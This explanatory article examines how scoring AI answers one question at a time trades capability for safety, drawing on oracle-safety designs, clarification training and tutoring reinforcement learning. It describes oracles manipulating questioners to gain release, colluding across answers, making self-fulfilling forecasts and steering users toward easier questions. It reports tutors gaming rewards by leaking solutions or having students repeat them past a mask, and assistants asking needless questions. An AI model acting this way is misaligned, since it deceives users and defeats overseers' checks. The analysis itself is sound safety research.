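# Capability costs of scoring AI answers one question at a time

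## What per-question scoring is and what it rules out

Per-question scoring is a way of training an AI system that answers questions. Each answer is scored on its own quality, and nothing that happens on later questions changes that score. A tutoring program trained this way is scored on the hint it gives now, whether or not the pupil passes an exam a month later. The rule matters especially for oracles, AI systems whose only actions are answers to questions, because it affects how much an oracle's score can rise through influence over the questioner, the person who asks the questions and decides what to ask next.

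In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers, even if it sends no emails and moves no machinery. A capable enough oracle might trick or persuade those people into giving it more control. In a thought experiment, they deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle has unlimited intelligence and at least one possible output would lead to its release and the highest reward of all. They assume this because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones.

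### Reward, horizon and credit

A reward is a number that scores what the system did, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In a conversation the designers also have to decide which rewards count toward which answers. Write r₀ for the reward of the present answer, r₁ for the reward of the next one, and so on. The credit for the present answer is then

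r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward three answers away counts for 0.9³, or about 73%, of its face value. The horizon is the number of later answers that the sum includes before it stops. Per-question scoring sets the discount factor to zero, or the horizon to zero, which comes to the same thing: only r₀ survives. Cumulative scoring lets later terms in. Its extreme form is the plain sum, with γ = 1 and every later answer counted in full.

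Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier answer or step deserves credit for a later result. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, explains that this is hard because useful decisions, such as when to search and what to retrieve, happen at different times, so a reward that arrives only at the end can over-credit the last step and under-credit the ones that made it possible. *EIBench* (2026), which covers training and testing AI systems on managing a user's emotions, describes the same problem in conversations, where one final score cannot show which turn helped and which hurt. Per-question scoring avoids the problem because it never uses later results to score an earlier answer, but this also means that an answer gets no credit for preparing a later success.

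Much chatbot training has worked this way, for reasons that have little to do with oracles. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) describe rewarding only the next turn as typical for large language models, and *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that most existing reinforcement learning for these models is single-turn. Newer training for agents that use tools over many steps is an exception. Wu and colleagues treat rewarding only the next turn as a defect to fix, while Armstrong and O'Rourke require it as a safeguard. These positions are compatible because a rule can make a system both safer and less helpful, in which case the size of each effect matters.

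### The episodic requirement

Armstrong and O'Rourke's demand belongs to a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. The oracle picks its answer from a list that the designers have written so that no entry could lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list holds only "yes" and "no". The reward must also be episodic, meaning that the oracle cares only about the score for its next answer, not about what happens many questions later. Caring, in this literature, need not involve feelings. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, uses a minimal definition in which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence what it outputs.

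The requirement exists because answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers are confident that none of the 2⁵ = 32 possible 5-bit messages can do harm. Now they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the other 5. Each half would be one of the 32 safe messages, but the joined message would be one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, some of which could be harmful.

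The danger of the split depends on when the designers can score each half. If they can check the first half without the second, they can run the first oracle, reward it, and shut it down before starting the second, so neither oracle's reward depends on what the other does. If they need the second half to check the first, both rewards are undecided at the same time, and each oracle can raise its reward by supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that a single oracle with a reward spread over several questions is in much the same position as several oracles with one question each. Such an oracle could collude with itself from one answer to the next.

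Per-question scoring requires each answer to have its own score, which must be final before the next answer can affect it. The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are therefore those that break into small parts that somebody can verify one by one. Plenty of valuable work does not break up like that. The opening steps of an investigation, for example, often can't be judged until the later steps are known, so one drawback of the rule is clear before any experiment.

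Several questions can sometimes be scored together, though. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only on rare occasions when the system hides its answer from everyone and an automatic process compares that answer with what happens. On those occasions, they allow a batch of questions with the scores added together. Nobody reads any of the answers before the scoring ends, so no answer can influence a later question. Adding up scores is therefore dangerous only when someone reads one answer before the next question is asked, as in any ordinary conversation.

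A reader of *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced this work, asked why the oracle would not put the same manipulative message into every answer until somebody read it and let the system out. The author replied that the designers define the reward, so they can make it end with the episode, and that they can also train the oracle episodically. That answers the objection as far as the reward goes, but a commenter under *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* thought that getting an oracle to care only about the question in front of it "may be a hard problem".

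### What a single question leaves open

Per-question scoring stops an answer from affecting the scores of later answers, but the answer can still affect the event that decides its own score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains that designers can build a question-answering system without long-term goals and one of its answers may still become a self-fulfilling prophecy. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who has to forecast the team's result. He can forecast a defeat and then make sure of it by playing badly.

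Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose customers and investors react to published forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 ends up with 7.8 if the published forecast is 6. The counterfactual oracle learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. By the same formula, an oracle scored on the public result could reach zero error by forecasting 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would raise the company's profit by 4.5 and get full marks under per-question scoring.

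There is only one such forecast here. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that when several answers would each make themselves true, a predictor scored against events can lower its error by picking whichever suits it. For the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke advise choosing questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a stricter rule that would close this gap as well. Their predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data, and no part of its training may reward, penalise or select it for what its answers cause once people use them. The ban covers an answer's effects on its own question as well as on later ones. Effects observed later may enter only as ordinary data in a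 fresh training run. This rule would exclude the low-bandwidth oracle, whose reward depends on what happens after people act on its answer. That would be a real loss, because Armstrong and O'Rourke value the oracle for goals nobody can specify in advance, of the "we'll know it when we see it" kind. Per-question scoring is looser than this rule but stricter than cumulative scoring, because it lets an answer earn credit through its effects on the world only until its own question closes.

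### Memory is not credit

An AI scored one question at a time can still use the earlier conversation. Wu and colleagues write the usual single-turn objective as a sum of terms R(mⱼ | tⱼʰ), where mⱼ is the model's reply at turn j and tⱼʰ is the whole conversation up to that point. Each reply can draw on that history but receives credit only for its own term. Human labelling works the same way. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which annotators see the conversation so far and rank candidate replies for the next turn only.

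A system under per-question scoring can use everything the questioner has said, including a correction from ten turns ago. If she has already explained which of two meanings she intended, an answer that fits that meaning scores well. But the system gets no credit for having asked the question that prompted her to explain.

A system without memory can also be scored across many questions. Bengio and colleagues make their predictor stateless, so its output depends only on the current query. They list this as a further mitigation, in addition to the rule about training signals. Under cumulative scoring, an oracle with no memory could still learn to steer the questioner, because the questioner remembers earlier answers. If the oracle habitually made hard topics sound tedious, the questioner would ask easier questions later, even though the oracle kept no record of what it had done.

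### Three moves, scored both ways

Steering is behaviour that raises the system's score by changing what the questioner asks, believes or rewards. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one form of it in a contest for good questions to ask oracles. If an oracle's goal includes its performance on later questions, he wrote, it has an incentive to use the first question to get an easier second one. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* lists a small award to him for his critique of another entry.

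This example uses invented numbers to compare steering with two kinds of help whose benefits also come late. Each score is the difference from what a plain, direct answer would have scored.

- A clarifying question costs 0.3 of a point now, since it leaves the request unanswered, and returns 0.6 on the next answer.
- Steering toward easier questions costs 0.15 now, since part of the answer goes on the nudge, and returns 0.1 on each of the next 20 answers.
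- Withholding a solution from a learner costs 0.3 now and returns 1 point ten questions later, when the practice shows.

| Move | Effect now | Total effect later | Credit under per-question scoring | Credit under a plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Steering toward easier questions | −0.15 | +2.0 | −0.15 | +1.85 |
| Withholding a solution | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |

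Training discourages all three moves under per-question scoring and encourages all three under the plain sum, so neither extreme distinguishes help from steering. Discount factors and cut-offs between the extremes would favour some moves over others.

Summed scores cannot be used to distinguish clarifying questions, withheld solutions and steering, because all three give up some score now to change what the questioner says next, asks next or is able to do. The clarifying question and the withheld solution leave her better served, while steering leaves her with better answers to questions she might not otherwise have asked. They differ in whether she would agree to the change, which the sum does not include.

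In this example, the plain sum also favours steering most, giving it about six times the credit of the clarifying question. That result follows from the invented numbers, but the pattern behind it is more general. A lasting shift toward easier questions adds a little credit on every answer, so its total grows with the length of the conversation, whereas a clarifying question adds credit only once. Per-question scoring removes that growth, but the remaining margin against steering is thin. Steering lowers the score of the present answer by only 0.15, so a scorer that overrated it by 0.2 would still favour it, even with no future credit.

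In the example, switching from the plain sum to per-question scoring therefore loses 1 point of useful help (0.3 plus 0.7) and removes 1.85 points of incentive to control the questioner. The same two quantities exist in real systems, but in less convenient units. Experiments measure the lost usefulness in accuracy, time spent or user satisfaction. The removed incentive is how much more a system could have scored by steering the person who asks.

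## An assistant that learns to ask before it answers

A clarifying question usually helps within a turn or two, so it is one of the easier kinds of delayed help to measure. Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM, a training method that rewards each reply based on how the next few turns go. They also trained versions with rewards based only on the reply itself, so their experiments give a first estimate of how much per-question scoring reduces capability.

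### Why an immediate score favours guessing

In one test conversation, a user, played by another language model, asked for a function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words and punctuation marks) with the software library NLTK. The request left several things open, such as which tokenizer to use and whether to clean the text first. Llama-3.1-8B, the model before CollabLLM's training, wrote a complete function at once. Without being asked, it put the text in lower case and removed punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). The user later corrected these assumptions, but the final code was still wrong because of missing stopwords. CollabLLM first asked about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation, and its final code passed every test.

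Wu and colleagues then scored the two opening replies in isolation. A judge model that rated helpfulness gave the guess a higher score. Its instructions were to score replies by whether they gave the user enough information to act on, with the lowest marks for replies without useful information for solving the problem. A clarifying question contains no solution, so it scores low on that scale. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, because the guess contained wrong code and the question contained none.

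*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, so a guess is right half the time and has an expected score of 0.5. If asking raises the chance of a right answer to 0.95, the question is worth 0.45. Under per-question scoring, however, the question scores 0 because the 0.95 is credited to the next reply, so even a guess that is right only one time in ten has a higher expected score than asking.

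### The multiturn-aware reward

CollabLLM replaces the immediate score with an average over simulated futures. For a reply m at turn j, given the conversation so far and the user's goal g, the multiturn-aware reward is

MR(m) = E[ R*(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation | g) ]

where E stands for the average over continuations and R* scores a whole conversation. In practice, the system simulates three continuations per reply and cuts each off after a window of w further turns. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It knows the goal, but its instructions tell it to start with vague requests and to supply details when the assistant asks for them. The window w is the horizon, with no discount inside it.

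The conversation score has three parts:

R* = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judged engagement

Task success compares the final product with a reference. Documents are scored with BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with a target article. Code is scored by its pass rate on tests, and mathematics by whether the answer is correct. The second part penalises length, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For code and mathematics, the penalty per token (λ) is 0.0005 and the total is capped at 1, so text beyond 2,000 tokens adds no further penalty. For the last part, a judge model scores how engaging and interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1.

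With this formula, the tokenizer question scored slightly higher than the guess even when the score covered only the reply itself (w = 0), because the question had a smaller length penalty and a higher engagement mark. At w = 2 and w = 3 it scored much higher than the guess, because the simulated conversations included the correct code that followed.

### What the longer window bought

To isolate the effect of the horizon, Wu and colleagues trained document-editing assistants with different rewards. Three were immediate: helpfulness, task success, and the full formula at w = 0. The others used the full formula at w = 1, 2 and 3, so they differed from the w = 0 version only in horizon. Compared with that version, the longer windows gave better documents, fewer tokens and higher interactivity, and widening the window generally helped further. Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 to balance these gains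 against the computation needed to simulate more turns. They did not consider safety in that choice, and they did not measure steering at any window length in the ablation (the comparison of versions with parts of the reward changed or removed).

The main results cover three tasks, all with simulated users. The prompted model is the same Llama model with instructions to ask clarifying questions and think about the user's long-term goal. The CollabLLM column shows the version trained on comparisons between its own replies.

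| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics, correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Document editing, thousand tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Coding, thousand tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Mathematics, thousand tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.37 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baselines. The absolute gains were 1.8 BLEU points, 2 points in coding and 4 in mathematics, and the trained assistant still got about five in six mathematics problems wrong. Neither baseline was trained on these tasks, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself, whatever its horizon. The ablation avoids that problem but covers only document editing.

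They also tested the assistants on 201 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people finished 10.4% faster. The share who rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 39.3% to 56.9%. Ratings of the untrained model fell in the later turns while CollabLLM's rose, as one would expect if early questions help later. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study had no group using an assistant trained at w = 0, so it can't show how much of the improvement for real users came from the horizon.

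### The price on clear questions

An assistant that has learned to ask may also ask when it should simply answer. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories in which some questions are ambiguous. The assistant should ask about the ambiguous questions and answer the clear ones. Correct behaviour rose from 16.3% to 52.8% on ambiguous questions but fell from 90.4% to 72.3% on clear ones, so the assistant asked a needless question in more than a quarter of the clear cases.

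The trained assistant gains 36.6 points on ambiguous questions and loses 18.1 on clear ones, so it makes more correct choices overall only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. This assumes that a needless question is as bad as a wrong guess. It is probably less bad for a quick factual query, but needless questions add up for someone who asks dozens of clear questions a day.

Later methods are better at choosing when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) re-ran CollabLLM's approach on a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, and compared it with a method that trains the assistant to weigh the value of clarification. On IN3, a test with vague and clear instructions, CollabLLM's approach correctly judged whether an instruction was vague 67.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for the newer method. Much of CollabLLM's loss on clear questions may therefore come from how it learned to ask, and a longer horizon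 would not necessarily cause it.

### Asking without a longer horizon

Prompting takes fewer resources than the other alternatives. In the table above, instructions alone delivered 61% of CollabLLM's total gain over the untrained model in document editing, 46% in coding and 27% in mathematics. But the prompted model followed its instructions rigidly and asked unnecessary questions, and participants in the user study took longer with it than with the untrained model. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for each turn they use, found a similar trade-off: giving a model one worked example could reduce the number of turns, but sometimes made the model less successful.

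The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks with information left vague or removed. Each model ran inside four harnesses, the programs that supply an agent with tools and context. When the goal was unclear, agents' completion rate was 57 percentage points lower than with full instructions. How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers can change this behaviour substantially without changing the training reward.

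Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run in which an agent had asked a question with the average result under full instructions. By this estimate, asking recovered much of the unfinished work but left most of the rule violations in place. When the rules were unclear, task completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 points. An agent that does not know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it, so a reward for better questions would help only if it taught agents to suspect that rules were missing.

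Another approach, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the usual training procedure but shows annotators how the conversation continues before they rank the replies. A simulated user answers each clarifying question, the model gives its final answer, and the label depends on whether that answer is what the user wanted. Several simulated users who mean different things by the same request judge each reply, and the reply that satisfies the most users ranks highest. If a direct answer satisfies as many users as a clarifying question, the direct answer ranks higher, which discourages unnecessary questions.

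The test used 1,960 short factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. F1 here measures how well a system's answers match the full set of answers that different users expected. Llama 2, the oldest of the three models, had an F1 of 21.1 when it answered directly, 25.9 after learning to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4, 28.3 with labels from a reward model given only the reply, and 32.8 with labels from simulated next turns. Llama 3 scored 24.8, 31.5, 30.9 and 36.5 under the same four conditions, so labels that ignored the next turn made it slightly worse than imitation alone.

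Imitation, which uses no later results, accounted for between 41% and 60% of the total improvement on the three models. Looking one turn ahead accounted for most of the rest. But every system in this comparison that asks does so on every question, so the figures measure only how well it chose what to ask. When Zhang and colleagues let Llama 2 decide whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It did better at recognising questions it could already answer correctly.

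Labels from simulated next turns do not fully satisfy per-question scoring, because the clarifying question earns credit for the answer that follows, though for nothing after it. If designers treat the clarifying question and the final answer as parts of one request, they can stop scoring when that request is complete, so the assistant earns nothing for making the user's next request easier. This leaves less room for steering than scoring a set number of turns regardless of what the user brings up.

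The assistant must also answer well after the user clarifies. Zhang and colleagues used separate models for asking and for answering afterwards, and F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points when they merged the two. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same weakness as its main finding and identifies the answer after the clarification as the bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. Per-question scoring can easily train that step because the conversation already contains everything the assistant needs.

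### Dividing one score among the turns

A single score at the end of a conversation brings back the problem of credit assignment. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution called ITPO. A second copy of the language model learns to predict the final score from the text. For each token, ITPO takes the difference between the log probabilities assigned by this copy and by a frozen reference model, then adds up the differences over each reply. The normalised version converts these totals into shares that sum to one and gives each reply its share of the final score. If a conversation scores 0.8 and the first reply has a share of 0.5, that reply gets 0.4.

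They trained Qwen2.5-3B against simulated users on three tasks, including a mathematics task in which the user reveals only part of the problem and the assistant has to ask for the rest. Under one of their training algorithms, the assistant answered 29.1% of the problems correctly when every reply received the whole final score, 30.0% when the score was split at random, and 32.5% when it was split with normalised ITPO. On document writing, BLEU rose from 37.4 with the shared score to 44.8 with ITPO. In one mathematics conversation, ITPO soon gave the most credit to the first reply, where resolving the ambiguity mattered most. People who picked the best and worst replies in 32 conversations agreed with the method on 47 or 48 of 64 choices, compared with an expected 16 for random picks.

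ITPO gives each reply its own share of the credit, which is more precise, but that share still comes from a result that depends on later turns. If an early reply succeeded by talking the user into an easier request, a method that finds the decisive reply would reward it more reliably than one that spreads the score evenly.

### A direct comparison, and the trouble with simulated users

The cleanest measurement of the capability lost to per-question scoring is in an appendix to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026). They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in two ways, with the same judges, scoring rules and training algorithm. The single-turn version continued real logged conversations and was scored only on its next reply. The multi-turn versions held whole conversations of up to five turns with a simulated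 user and received one score at the end.

The benefit of multi-turn training depended on the simulated user used in training. When that user was a language model that had learned to imitate people from real chat logs, multi-turn training beat single-turn training by 0.9 to 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, across five kinds of simulated user at test time. Both scored far above the starting model, and single-turn training achieved 91% to 96% of the multi-turn gain. When the simulated user was a chatbot told to play a person, even the best multi-turn version did worse than single-turn training on some tests, by up to 4.1 points. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the single-turn assistant tied with the best multi-turn one, winning 49.3% of comparisons. WildBench scores only one final reply, so asking a good question earlier in the conversation doesn't raise the score.

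Even the small gap of 0.9 to 2.2 points may overstate the capability lost to single-turn scoring, because the single-turn version learned from other models' conversations while the multi-turn versions learned from their own. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that a model trained only on other models' conversations gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, and that the possible loss grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. In their experiments, training on live conversations clearly beat training on logged ones. Designers could remove this handicap and still keep the horizon at zero by scoring each reply separately within the model's own conversations, but neither team tested this.

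A second problem with simulated users, which Wang, Yuan and colleagues found, is that chatbots playing users tend to accept wrong answers or give away the right one, and assistants learn to exploit this. Suh and colleagues saw the effect in a test with 283 real people. The assistant trained against a role-playing chatbot won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained against the imitator of real users won 58.1%. CollabLLM's simulated user is also a role-playing chatbot, so the first result is hard to reconcile with the gains Wu and colleagues found among real writers. The two studies used different starting models and rewards, and CollabLLM's token penalty and engagement score may explain part of the disagreement.

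### Whether to reward engagement

The engagement mark makes CollabLLM's gains harder to interpret. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that is very engaging and asks all relevant questions, and give a low mark to one that asks few. Training on this mark therefore rewards asking questions, whether or not the answers improve the result. In document editing, CollabLLM scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity, compared with 62 for the prompted model, but its BLEU score was only 1.8 points higher. *CollabBench* (2026), which also rewards communication, treats frequent but uninformative messages as a form of reward hacking and adds a quality judge to discourage them.

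An engagement mark could also reward an assistant for steering the user into choices she would not otherwise have cared about, because each choice gives it another question to ask. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". A writer may want that kind of help, but the mark would be just as high if the new ideas only prolonged the conversation. Task success is less likely to reward steering, because it compares the result with a reference that existed before the conversation.

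M R and colleagues show that an assistant can learn to ask questions without any reward for engagement. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The only reward was the share of hidden details in the final description. When the model could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could ask none, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses.

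In a preregistered study, 76 people used the untrained and the trained assistant to recreate images. With the trained assistant, they answered fewer questions per image (2.8 versus 4.9), finished sooner (440 seconds versus 534) and got images closer to the originals. Its questions were longer, though, and people read and wrote more text in total. Training for engagement for its own sake would not have favored asking fewer questions.

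The assistant could not earn more reward in this training by steering the user's preferences, because the simulated user worked from a fixed description and the reward depended on how well the result matched it. The people in the study also had a fixed target, a photograph that stayed on the screen. Someone planning an essay often has no such target and forms her preferences partly in response to the assistant's questions. The finished essay can then score higher because the assistant understood what she wanted, or because it persuaded her to want something easier to write.

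## A tutor that must withhold the answer

A clarifying question delays the solution by a turn or two, but a good tutor may never give it, which makes teaching the hardest case for per-question scoring. A student who asks how to solve an equation often learns more by finding the next step herself, but the benefit appears only when she tries a similar equation without help. If a judge scores the tutor's reply on how fully it answers her question, the complete solution scores highest. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from education research on the trade-off in how much help to give. A student can get stuck with too little help, but she learns nothing if the tutor does the work for her.

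### Practice grades and exam grades

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students came from about fifty classrooms, and the four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

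During practice, students using GPT Base earned grades 48% higher than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that on a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

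A score based on practice grades would therefore have favoured both programs over the textbook, although GPT Base harmed exam results and GPT Tutor made no difference to them. It would still have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the exam did. The rankings may match partly because the teachers' input made GPT Tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give away answers.

Even a short session can have this effect. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people recruited online 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of the last three, compared with 77% in the control group. An earlier trial found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its entry rule probably kept more weak participants in the AI group. In the later trial, the 61%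 of AI users who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well on a pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the difference does not prove that hints protected them.

But withholding the answer is not always best. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, worked solutions written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help. A tutor that never showed solutions would miss those gains. The best reply depends on what the student can already do and how she will use the help, and the tutor doesn't yet know how she will use it when it replies.

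### Rewarding the student's next reply

A tutor can earn credit for a result that arrives very soon, namely whether the student's next message is correct. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several candidate replies for each point in a dialogue, some from human tutors and some from language models. They scored each candidate as

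s = λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the predicted probability that the student's next message will be correct, r is GPT-4o's rating of the reply on a teaching rubric, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them. A separate model trained on tutoring dialogues supplied y. With λ at 0.5, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

This is still per-question scoring, because nothing after the student's next message counts. A tutor can also learn to withhold answers without credit for later results, because one rubric item is whether the reply avoids giving the final answer, which GPT-4o can check by reading the reply. Designers who already know that withholding helps can include it in the immediate score.

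The predicted chance that the student's next message would be correct was 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with the human tutors. The trained tutor's rubric score was 9.37 out of 10, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. It raised the chance of a correct message mostly by setting smaller tasks. In one problem, a student had to find the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o worked out the cost of half a dozen and asked for the total profit. The trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's question.

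Breaking a problem into steps is good teaching, but a tutor optimized only for correct student replies would do the same. The tutor asks the question that decides its own score, so it can raise that score by asking easier questions, even when only the next student message counts. The rubric limits this by rewarding substantial guidance, and rubric scores generally fell as Scarlatos and colleagues gave more weight to the student's correctness. They did not try the tutor with real students or give a test after the dialogue, so the experiment cannot show whether the small steps helped students learn.

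### Rewarding success at the end of the dialogue

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, moved the reward to the end of the dialogue. In their method, now known as TutorRL, a Qwen2.5-7B tutor and a student simulated by Llama-3.1-8B discuss one mathematics problem for up to 16 turns. The student then attempts the same problem several times with the whole dialogue still in its context. The reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any judge finds that the tutor gave the solution away or taught badly. Every tutor reply receives the same credit.

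| Version | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leaked the solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

Without a penalty for leaks, training the tutor on the student's later result tripled the share of dialogues in which it gave the solution away. The student could copy the solution, so giving it away was the easiest way to raise the reward. Rewarding a later result therefore does not produce teaching unless the later test measures learning. The penalty reduced leaks but also reduced the measured gain, and it is unclear from the figures how much of the lost gain came only from copying.

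Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also trained a tutor on the judges' approval alone, without rewarding the student's success. It leaked the answer in only 3.4% of dialogues but raised the solve rate by just 7.6 points. Comparable versions that were also rewarded for the student's success raised it by 12.6 and 20.5 points. Approval of the tutor's manner was enough to teach it to withhold the answer, but rewarding the student's later success produced gains that the judges' criteria alone did not.

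A comparison in *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing when the reward should arrive. UCO scores every tutor turn for up to ten turns, with a discount factor of 0.95. The paper reports that TutorRL's reward, used in the same training procedure, did worse on solve rate, leaks and teaching quality. But UCO adds up its discounted scores and credits the total to the whole dialogue, so it is also a form of cumulative scoring. Its scores measure different things from TutorRL's, too. One part tracks how confidently the simulated student would produce a correct response, and another rewards hints that offer slightly less help than the level at which the student does best. Removing the hint-level part cut the solve-rate gain from 30.2 to 23.5 points, so much of UCO's advantage could come from what it measures.

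### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues kept the reward at the end but changed the test. Their method, EDUARDO, uses 8,671 pairs of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the second problem in each pair by changing the numbers or story of the first while keeping the solution method. For example, one original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant uses 34,034 instead.

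1. Before any dialogue, the simulated student (again Llama-3.1-8B) attempts the variant 16 times. The share it gets right is p_pre.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The dialogue has a limit of 22 turns, including an opening system message, which leaves up to 11 turns for the tutor.
3. The system replaces every tutor message with a placeholder, so that the student sees only what it wrote itself.
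4. The student attempts the variant 16 more times. The share it gets right is p_post.

The reward starts from the normalised learning gain:

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) if p_post is higher than p_pre, and p_post − p_pre otherwise.

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 10 of 16 afterwards. The gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, so the tutor closed half the distance to a perfect score. If the student falls from 4 correct attempts to 2, the gain is −0.125. A further factor reduces positive gains when the tutor writes or reasons at length.

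The dialogue must also pass two gates, each decided by a majority of three votes from a judge model. A tutor fails the correctness gate if it states something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the handover gate if it gives the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out every step so that only arithmetic remains. If the tutor phrases the key step as a question, the judge treats it as a statement. If the tutor fails either gate, the reward is −0.2 regardless of what the student learned.

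Hiding the tutor's words did not by itself stop reward hacking. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's messages, where the mask did not hide it. The correctness gate now also fails a tutor that asks the student to repeat something the tutor has just supplied.

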